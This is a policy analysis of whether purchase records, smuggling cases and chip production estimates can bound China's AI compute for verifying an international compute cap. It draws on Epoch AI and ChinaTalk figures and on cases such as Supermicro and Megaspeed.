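# Whether procurement intelligence can bound a rival state's total AI compute

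## The question and the argument behind it

Procurement intelligence is what one state can learn about another's programme from its purchases, including who sold what to whom, through which intermediaries, and how the goods and money moved. The most important purchase for artificial intelligence (AI) is the AI chip, a processor built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend. If two rival states agreed to limit their AI computing capacity ("compute"), each would want to know whether the other was complying. One way to check without entering the other's buildings would be to add up the AI chips it had bought, legally and illegally, and those it had made at home. It is unclear whether this total would give a firm upper limit or only a best guess.

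Almost all the published evidence concerns China. It comes from researchers outside China, mostly Western, who mainly wanted to learn how well US export controls work. The compute cap is still hypothetical.

### AI chips and how to add them up

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat chips as governments' best means of controlling AI, because nobody can train or run a leading AI model without AI chips, only a handful of companies design and fabricate them, and a seller can withhold them. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains the public database *AI Chip Sales* because the number of AI chips in the world, and how fast it grows, largely determines how much research developers can do and how many models they can train and run.

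AI chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to measure total compute, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. ("8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, and "dense" means that the figure excludes any speedup from skipping zeros.) Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. For chips that do not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion database, uses 16-bit performance instead.

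One weakness of H100e as a unit for a cap is that it rests on paper specifications and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a summary of the group's recent work, reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A cap written in H100e would have missed much of that gain.

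### What a cap would limit

A compute cap could apply to a state's total, to any one cluster (a set of AI chips networked to work on one task) or to any one training run, and an outsider would need different information to check each. Purchases bear most directly on the total. They reveal much less about how the buyer arranged the chips afterwards, which an outsider would need to know to check a limit on cluster size.

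Even a perfect chip count would not be enough to verify a limit on training runs, since a thousand chips running for a hundred days do as much work as a hundred thousand running for one. Scher and Thiergart would check such a limit in two steps. Inspectors first locate the chips, and the operator of each data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. The second step does not cover hidden chips, because no one asks their operator to account for them. The size of the undeclared stock therefore matters under every kind of cap, though it is the whole question only under a cap on total compute.

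### The export controls that made diversion worth measuring

Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the best AI chips openly, and the purchases appeared in ordinary sales figures. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, announced restrictions on sending China advanced chips and the equipment and support it could use to make its own. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) cites weapons development and surveillance as the reasons. BIS tightened these controls in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that current AI chips need and that few firms can make, as the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains.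 In April 2025 the department began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the 2023 tightening and the H20 restriction both made smuggling more attractive. This led to diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country for which they were not authorised.

President Trump agreed in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell its older H200 to approved Chinese buyers, and BIS licensed the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. But as Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, it is unclear how many of these chips were shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped sending H200s to China.

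Then, on 16 November 2026, BIS turned to chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (operations per second multiplied by the bit width of the numbers). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is roughly the peak output of 750 H100s.

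The controls drove part of the trade underground, but they also generate much of the evidence about it. The November rule requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a raised risk of diversion. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), US-headquartered buyers are exempt only if the seller files monthly reports listing the product, quantity, destination and ultimate owners of the parties. Outside researchers don't have these reports and must rely on public information. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and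 January 2026. The chips were bundled into larger contracts and routed through companies without the proper credentials. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

These are small sums in a trade where a single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips named in the documents.

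### Estimates, upper bounds and verification

A tally like the one from C4ADS is a lower bound on the true number. The Federal Reserve (2026) gave the same warning about a chart of AI clusters by country, in which the Chinese data cover only verified systems. A lower bound can show that a state has exceeded a cap, but it cannot show that the state has stayed within one.

A hypothetical case illustrates the other terms. A state has promised to hold no more than 1,000,000 H100e. Its rival has records of 400,000 H100e in legal imports, puts domestic production at 200,000 and has discovered 50,000 that were smuggled in. The floor is therefore 650,000. The rival's analysts think the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that has been discovered, is about a quarter. That would make the diverted total 200,000 and the state's whole stock 800,000. The 800,000 figure is an estimate, meaning a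 most likely value that depends on assumptions about undetected diversion. By this estimate, the state is complying.

The analysts admit, though, that the detection rate might be as low as a tenth. Diverted chips would then come to 500,000 and the stock to 1,100,000, which is over the cap. They also took their detection rates from cases of commercial smugglers, who have to find customers and so leave traces. If a government organised the purchases itself and tried hard to hide them, perhaps one diverted chip in twenty would be detected, and the stock would be 1,600,000.

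An upper bound is a value that the true total exceeds only with a stated small probability, even if the rival is hiding chips. The 1,100,000 in the example is the top of the analysts' range but not an upper bound, because the range assumes that nobody was working against these analysts in particular. Epoch AI's range for the compute smuggled to China through 2025, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, is likewise an estimate. Its top end is useful for judging export controls, but it can serve as an upper bound for a treaty only if its assumptions would still hold when a government was trying to defeat them.

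A treaty partner would use such numbers for verification. Scher and Thiergart use the term for any process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is keeping to agreed rules, usually because it would expose a breach. They assume an opponent willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. In the example, the rival could verify the cap only with an upper bound below 1,000,000 or with further access, such as inspectors who count chips. The figure of 1,600,000 does not establish a breach either, because the state may hold 700,000 and have no way to prove it.

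### The accounting identity

The sum that an outsider has to do, with every term in H100e, is:

compute in the country = recorded imports + diverted chips + domestic production − chips retired

compute available to the state = compute in the country + capacity rented abroad

Domestic production needs its own term because China now relies on it heavily. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei's chips now provide more of China's compute than Nvidia's do, measured by rated performance. Rated performance may overstate what the Huawei chips can do.

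Retirements matter less for now. Sales have grown so fast that the last two years of shipments make up most of the world's stock, and Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. This is safe for an upper bound because ignoring retirements can only overstate the total. If a cap lasted for years, however, the stock would age, and ignoring retirements would begin to raise false alarms that a state had exceeded the cap.

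Published figures most often leave out rented capacity. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, and its ownership database counts rented compute under the cloud company that owns the chips. That database also excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese total. Two figures for "China's compute" may therefore measure different things. Based on customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 in China, including Chinese-made chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counts large clusters, puts China's share at 15% of the performance in its dataset. These figures are compatible, but neither sets an upper limit on China's compute.

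The identity gives an upper bound if the outsider has a ceiling for each of the three terms that add to the stock. Suppose each ceiling has a 2% chance of being too low. The true total can exceed the sum of the ceilings only if at least one term exceeds its own ceiling, so the chance that the total does so is at most 6%, even if the errors are correlated. This matters because a state determined to cheat would probably smuggle more and manufacture more in secret at the same time. But the bound requires a ceiling for every term. Excellent data on imports and domestic production cannot make up for a diverted flow that could be any size, and if the cap covers rented capacity, that needs a ceiling too.

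### Four premises

The argument that procurement intelligence can verify a cap on a state's total compute has four premises:

1. Sellers, customs offices and regulators record the supply of foreign-made AI chips well enough to show how many exist and where most of them went.
2. An outsider can set an upper limit on the number of diverted chips.
3. An outsider can set an upper limit on domestic production.
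4. The compute that could still be hidden after all this is too little to matter.

Better data could in principle settle the claims about supply, diversion and production. Whether the hidden remainder matters depends on what a state could do with it, and that changes with time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. A hidden stock that was harmless when the parties signed could therefore become dangerous even if no chips were added to it. The parties to any agreement have to specify how much hidden compute they will tolerate, a problem that the AI 2040 "Plan A" proposal also faces.

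Scher and Thiergart expect counting chips to be more reliable than searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips and the machinery is scarce enough that governments could probably prevent covert production for years. But their argument only partly supports the four premises, because the registries, inspectors and monitored factories they have in mind all need the other side's consent. They also concede that nobody has centrally tracked the millions of AI chips already in use.

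In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper written largely at RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues are more doubtful about what a state can learn without consent. They include national intelligence among their six layers of verification but call its effectiveness unclear. They rank satellite images and open-source information even lower, as supplements.

The alternative to bounding the total is to look for large clusters. Scher and Thiergart grant that this may work if the sites that matter hold more than 50,000 AI chips each. They still consider it the weaker method because a state might split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among twenty sites of 5,000 each, and they think a government could probably hide sites of that size.

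## Recorded sales and the chips they leave unexplained

An outsider can estimate China's stock of foreign-made AI chips from sales records in two ways. Adding up what Chinese customers bought gives a fairly precise figure for legal imports but misses diverted chips. Subtracting other owners' chips from total world production covers diverted chips too, but public records leave so many chips without a known owner that the resulting upper limit is very high.

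### Adding up sales to China

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published a detailed count in 2026 titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?* It estimates legal purchases from foreign suppliers at over 460,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. Like Epoch AI, it converts chips to H100e by their peak 8-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Period of sale to China | Number of chips | H100e |
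|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| AMD MI250X | to October 2022 | 3,000 | 582 |
| Nvidia A800 | to October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | to October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |
| AMD MI308X | 2025 | 32,500 | 21,523 |

These numbers are less exact than they look. ChinaTalk took them from Epoch AI, which usually divides a company's revenue by an estimated price because the companies seldom disclose how many chips they sold. For example, AMD reported $390 million of MI308X sales to China in 2025, and Epoch AI assumed a price of $12,000 per chip to get 32,500 chips.

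For the H20, Epoch AI assumed a 2024 price range of $10,000 to $15,000, slightly wider than the $12,000 to $15,000 in most reports. Analysts put that year's H20 revenue at just over $12 billion, which implies sales of about 1.2 million chips at the low price or 800,000 at the high one. The A100 figure is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and China's share may have been 10% to 20%.

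Errors of this size would not invalidate a treaty calculation. The top of ChinaTalk's range is only about 110,000 H100e above its central figure, and a government that could demand Nvidia's invoices would get a much more accurate estimate than outsiders working from the company's revenue. The premise that records show the supply is therefore nearly true for openly sold chips.

### The H200 sales of 2026

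ChinaTalk's count excludes the H200s that the US began to license in 2026, which are hard to add. In May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that each approved customer could buy up to 75,000 of the chips, but that none had arrived because Beijing had told companies to pause their orders. Deliveries began later in the year, and ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, which adds that Beijing wanted the chips kept in Hong Kong.

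Two figures from November 2026 are difficult to reconcile. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. As Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out, this covers all licensed Hopper products, and Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200. If all of it did, at the $22,000 to $30,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes for 2025, Nvidia sold 80,000 to 110,000 H200s. But CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites two unnamed people who say that about 600,000 H200s are sitting in Hong Kong. At the same prices, those would be worth $13 billion to $18 billion. Nvidia may still own most of them and so not yet have recorded them as sales, or the sources may be wrong.

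An H200 counts as about one H100e, since it differs from the H100 mainly in having more memory. The legal total therefore depends heavily on which H200s one includes:

- Counting only the chips that named or described companies have received, it rises to roughly 500,000 H100e.
- Counting everything Nvidia sold in the October quarter, it rises to between 540,000 and 570,000.
- Counting the reported stockpile in Hong Kong, it passes one million.

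The last step is partly a matter of definition. Hong Kong is Chinese territory with its own customs border, so an agreement would have to specify whether chips stored there count towards China's cap. The number of chips should be easier to settle, because the US licence terms required independent testing in the United States before export, which should give American officials better records than the press has.

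### Subtracting from world production

However good the sales records become, they cannot limit the number of chips that reached China without a recorded sale. World production can. Every foreign-made AI chip is either in China or somewhere else, so:

foreign-made chips in China ≤ all chips made outside China − chips confirmed to be elsewhere

This is a true ceiling however the chips reached China, and calculating it doesn't require guessing how much smuggling investigators have missed. Even if China hid its purchases perfectly, the hidden chips would still be in the remainder.

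In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace much of this remainder and leave "on the order of a million" chips unexplained.

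Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's announcement of the ownership database put Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world's total, and China's share at just over 5%. Both percentages fit a total of about 20 million H100e. The distinction between chips and H100e matters when searching for the missing hardware. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million unexplained H100e could be as few as 400,000 chips.

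A second adjustment is necessary because China's 1.12 million H100e includes chips made by Huawei. ChinaTalk, again using Epoch AI's data, estimates those at about 700,000 H100e. That leaves roughly 420,000 H100e of foreign-made chips that China is known to have bought. Adding the 3.36 million H100e with no listed owner gives a ceiling of about 3.8 million.

The ceiling is loose. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e of compute in total, including domestic chips and capacity rented abroad. A companion ChinaTalk article reached about the same number by working backwards from the computing that Chinese AI companies need. The 3.36 million H100e without a listed owner is larger than either estimate. ChinaTalk's estimate for foreign-made chips inside the country, both legal and smuggled, is only about 0.9 million H100e, less than a quarter of the ceiling.

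The ceiling is so high because it assumes any unlisted owner could be a front for China, though most surely are not. Epoch AI says the group includes dozens of "neoclouds" (small cloud companies that specialise in AI), businesses that buy their own chips, scientific laboratories and projects promoted by governments outside the US. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 data centre revenue to these government-backed projects and names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK as the main locations. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e.

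Each owner that an analyst can confirm lowers the ceiling. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, shows how precise an estimate can be when a company cooperates. It disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and then published its capacity every quarter. From these figures, Epoch AI calculated that CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, Epoch AI estimated that the chips in operation should have earned $4.9 billion that year, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

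If the same work on other owners reduced the unexplained part to a million H100e, the ceiling on foreign-made chips in China would fall to about 1.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten offer the million only as a rough expectation and do not list the owners who would account for the rest. Those owners' paperwork is also the least trustworthy. Epoch AI thinks most smuggled chips pass through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, and it notes an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered. If that is true, an analyst who subtracted the missing chips because Megaspeed had bought them would have wrongly lowered the ceiling.

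### Errors in the ledger

Even the figure of 15.7 million "traced" chips is mostly inferred from company accounts. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that share among Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what the companies spend on equipment. It sometimes has to infer which of the five companies Nvidia is referring to. The unlisted owners hold roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, which implies that Nvidia compute totals around 13 million H100e. For each percentage point of that total that Epoch AI wrongly assigns to the big companies, its estimate of the remainder would therefore be about 130,000 H100e too low.

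Nvidia does not know exactly where its chips end up. Much of its hardware goes first to companies that assemble servers, and sales records are less reliable after that first sale. Nvidia therefore estimates who the final customers are from purchase orders, product specifications and other sales data. It believes, for instance, that 76% of the data centre revenue from customers based in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

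An outsider could insist on knowing which building holds the chips as well as who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified facilities holding only 15% of the total. Subtracting those alone would leave about 17 million H100e that could in principle be in China. That ceiling is far too cautious, since Microsoft could hardly report several million chips it doesn't have without its auditors noticing. But somewhere between 17 million and 3.8 million, an analyst has to rely on companies' honesty instead of observation, and a treaty partner would have to decide which companies to believe.

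Ownership figures can also contain plain mistakes. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its figures because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category. This had inflated both that category and the world total by around 1 million H100e, or about 5% of the total. If Koopmanschap and Barten's 3.36 million predates the correction, the right figure is nearer 2.4 million.

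This mistake was harmless for an upper bound because it made the bound too high. Its size should still worry a treaty partner, because it was as large as the entire unexplained remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten hope to reach, and it occurred in a carefully documented database that nobody was trying to corrupt. A similar mistake in the other direction, such as crediting Oracle with a million H100e it did not own, would have hidden a very large stock of chips.

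Epoch AI's production model appears to undercount Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, but the model estimates 2.54 million. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the difference would be more than 1 million H100e. The model also estimates 300,000 more Hopper chips than Huang reported, which offsets part of the gap. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assumed too high a price or that Nvidia sold more of the weaker Blackwell models, in which case the gap in computing power would be smaller than the gap in chips.

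Errors in estimates of TPU production cancel out because Google owned practically every TPU made through 2025. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of Google's own TPU chips at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, a wide range for a calculation that depends on a remainder of 3 or 4 million. But if production was higher than Epoch AI estimates, Google's holdings were higher by the same amount, and the remainder does not change. Errors do affect the remainder when they involve chips with many buyers, which are mostly Nvidia's.

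An analyst could also check production against the supply of parts. Epoch AI separately estimates suppliers' output of processor wafers, advanced packaging and HBM. The scarcest of these limits how many AI chips can be built, and that limit does not depend on guesses about Nvidia's prices. The check would help establish how many chips exist, but not who has them.

The problem gets harder each year as the market grows. The 20.2 million H100e is the stock at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue has since doubled, from $57 billion to $115.8 billion in a year, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. If unlisted owners keep buying the same share of Nvidia's output, the remainder will grow as fast as the market, even if no more chips reach China. Chips in warehouses and in transit add more uncertainty. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory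 at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude, and chips can take weeks or months to get from a server assembler into a working data centre.

### How the unit changes the answer

All the figures so far measure arithmetic speed, which is a reasonable guide to how useful a chip is for training. But to run a finished model, the chip has to read large parts of the model from memory for each new word it produces, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

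Nvidia designed the H20 with low arithmetic speed and very fast memory. It counts as 0.15 H100e, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models to users. If an agreement rated chips by that use and counted each H20 as one H100, China's legal imports up to 2025 would be about 1.7 million H100e instead of 460,000. US export limits also put so much weight on arithmetic speed that the H20 complied with them. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calculates that the H100 and H200 exceed the US threshold for total processing performance almost tenfold.

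The choice of number format matters less. Epoch AI notes that a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the numbers are half as wide, so most comparisons between chips are similar in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. A cap meant to limit training could use H100e even though it leaves out memory, but a cap meant to limit how many AI systems a state can run would need a second measure based on memory speed.

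The parties would also have to decide which chips to count. Epoch AI tracks the most powerful chips and treats sales of Nvidia's weaker data centre chips as zero. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* cites the research firm IDC's count of 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025 alone. That is more than all the H20s in ChinaTalk's table, even though H20 sales stopped that April, so IDC was probably including weaker products. The gap may soon widen. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weak enough to export legally. Even if each had only a tenth of an H100's computing power, they would add 300,000 H100e, more than all the H20s China bought.

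### Retired chips

ChinaTalk's total is somewhat too high because it does not subtract chips that have burnt out. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years. The A100s that China bought before October 2022 are now at least four years old, and removing all of them would lower the legal total by about 62,000 H100e, or 13%.

Retired chips cause more trouble for the calculation from world production. Suppose an American cloud company scraps 50,000 old chips and reports only the chips it still uses. The scrapped chips remain in the production total but not in the company's reported holdings, so they count as unexplained and raise the upper bound on what China might have. As the world's stock ages, the unexplained remainder will include more scrapped chips unless owners keep proof of destruction.

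That proof would have to be strong, because a chip that one owner retires may still work. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave would retire nothing in 2026, since demand for older chips remained high. A company that claimed to have scrapped its chips could instead have sold them to a buyer in China.

### Capacity rented abroad

Chinese companies also use chips that never enter China. ChinaTalk estimates that they can access the equivalent of about 1.03 million H100s through foreign data centres, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is over a third of its estimated total and more than each of its estimates for legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production.

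ChinaTalk calls this figure "the mother of all uncertainties". It assigned a range to each known project, including data centres that serve Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia, and combined the ranges in a simulation. The largest unknown was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. ChinaTalk relied on tender documents and press reports for sites in the US, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, then applied a multiplier to allow for undiscovered access. When asked, none of the four major American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves firms with headquarters in China.

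Better ownership records would not show who uses a chip, since a chip owned by Oracle counts as traced even if ByteDance uses it all day. A chip's location does not show this either, because many of the large systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* are open to remote customers. The ceiling of 3.8 million H100e therefore applies only to foreign-made chips physically in China.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use much of the rented capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is not very convincing, because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data with each other inside the data centre, and the user in China mainly has to send the training data and collect the finished model. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China* reports that Chinese companies have already used computing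 power in Southeast Asia to train models. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, but the government could waive them to evade a cap.

The owners of rented capacity mostly operate outside China, where other governments can order them to identify their customers. The BIS rule of November 2026 moves towards this by setting a licensing threshold of roughly 750 H100s per data centre. The rule applies to new supplies of chips, so it does not reveal how much capacity Chinese companies were already renting. But if suppliers obeyed it, a Chinese buyer assembling another million H100e without a licence would have to spread them across more than 1,300 data centres.

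## How many chips have been diverted to China

The ceiling of 3.8 million H100e on foreign-made chips in China includes every diverted chip, however well hidden. Direct estimates of diversion are much lower, around half a million H100e, but analysts have to start from known cases and guess at the rest. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its central figure for the compute smuggled to China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

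Epoch AI's researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. Their diversion estimate starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains outside China, while their resale estimate starts with the dealers who sell restricted chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip is both diverted and resold, so the two totals should roughly agree. This applies even when a Chinese company buys chips through its own shell company, because the researchers count the transfer from the shell company to its owner as a resale.

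### From alleged cases to a total

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out cases where the diversion was known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea; other defendants not convicted |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Criminal investigation; no charges disclosed |
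| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 | Charges in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| Eight other cases | 17,000 | 17,000 | Prosecutions and press reports |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | |

(The entries are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.) The total in H100e is much higher than the number of chips because the two largest cases involve many B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100e. Those two cases make up almost 90% of the total.

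The researchers then make three adjustments. First, they use ranges for the big cases to allow for chips that never reached China. They assume that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers arrived, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Second, they count only about 80% of the remaining total, to allow for false or exaggerated reports. Third, they divide by an estimated detection rate of about 25% to account for undiscovered cases.

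Using middle values as a rough illustration, three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the others come to about 190,000 H100e. 80% of that is about 150,000, and dividing by a quarter gives 600,000.

Because every input is uncertain, Epoch AI runs this calculation as a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each input from its assumed range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median (middle) estimate of diverted compute is 530,000 H100e. The 90% range, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results, is 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

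A simulation of this kind shows what the analysts' assumptions imply when combined. It cannot test the assumptions, and more draws don't help if the true detection rate lies outside the range the analysts chose.

The low end of 180,000 is below the 282,000 in the table because some of the alleged chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI nevertheless says that more than 300,000 H100e almost certainly arrived. The diversion estimate alone doesn't justify that confidence, because if its results follow a lognormal curve (a skewed distribution with a long tail of high values), there is about a one in five chance that the total is below 300,000.

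### Supermicro

Supermicro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang Chang; and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, prosecutors allege that the three helped sell $2.5 billion of servers to a Southeast Asian company, intending the servers to go on to China. Court papers call the buyer only "Company-1".

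The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers Company-1 bought. Prosecutors have given a figure for what reached China only for late April to mid-May 2025. iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China* reports that they put it at about $510 million of servers. At the same mix of chips, that is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the table's figure for the case. Epoch AI assumes that at least half of the servers arrived, because the indictment also alleges that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many and that most of them went to China. This is a fair reading of the allegation, but "most" is much less precise than a count of shipments.

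The spring shipments were also rushed. A US rule requiring licences for chips sent to Southeast Asia was due to take effect in mid-May 2025, and Business Standard quotes a message in which Liaw allegedly urged an executive at Company-1 to hurry. Extending the pace of those weeks to a full year would give almost $9 billion, more than three times the value of the whole alleged scheme.

Sun later pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but press accounts don't give the number of servers he admitted diverting. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive. The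 court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November 2026. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court.

Supermicro itself is not a defendant, and it says the alleged conduct broke its own rules. Singapore announced on 13 November that it was investigating the company too. Tom's Hardware also reports that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

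In December 2025, a US Commerce Department officer inspected the supposed buyer to check on some of the servers. Prosecutors allege that those servers had already gone to China and that Sun had helped put replicas in their place. A treaty inspector counting chips at a foreign buyer's site would face the same problem.

### Megaspeed

The evidence on Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is weaker. The table's figure of 50,000 chips is the difference between two counts. According to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites.

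The missing chips could have been in storage or transit, in a building that Nvidia did not visit, or with a buyer in another country, so the researchers allow for the possibility that none of them reached China. The Megaspeed case still has a large effect on their diversion estimate, because dividing by a detection rate of one quarter counts each chip in the table four times. Half of Megaspeed's 111,000 H100e, cut by a fifth for unreliable reporting, adds nearly 180,000 H100e to the estimate. An audit that found all the chips in Malaysia would therefore lower the estimate substantially. The final figure would fall by less, because it also draws on the resale estimate.

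Such an audit may happen. Megaspeed said on 12 November 2026 that it had hired a US law firm to count its chips and review its compliance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The company did not say how many chips it owned. Malaysia is investigating whether Megaspeed's local subsidiary re-exported chips, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim says there is no evidence that its hardware left the country.

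The US Commerce Department opened its own investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer* reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The authorities had disclosed no charges by 16 November 2026.

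Megaspeed's history explains some of the suspicion. Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* reports that the company began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and became one of Asia's largest chip buyers within three years. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to company filings cited in The Business Times' *Jensen Huang’s alleged links to Chinese spy*. C4ADS examined its owners and found possible ties to China. US officials also reportedly believe that a former executive works for Chinese intelligence, a claim Beijing calls groundless. None of this shows where the chips are, but if the officials are right, Megaspeed could be the closest known example of government-directed buying, the kind of evasion a treaty partner would have to worry about.

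Some of Megaspeed's chips may count as rented rather than smuggled, if they are still in Malaysia and Chinese companies use them remotely. An analyst who takes the rented figure from one source and the smuggled figure from another could count the same chips twice.

### Better-documented cases

The best-supported case in the table makes up less than 1% of the table's total. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling in a scheme involving $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors said they had stopped about $100 million of the hardware from leaving. The remaining $60 million fits the 1,776 chips that Epoch AI counts as having arrived, at about $34,000 each, so an outsider can check this number in two ways.

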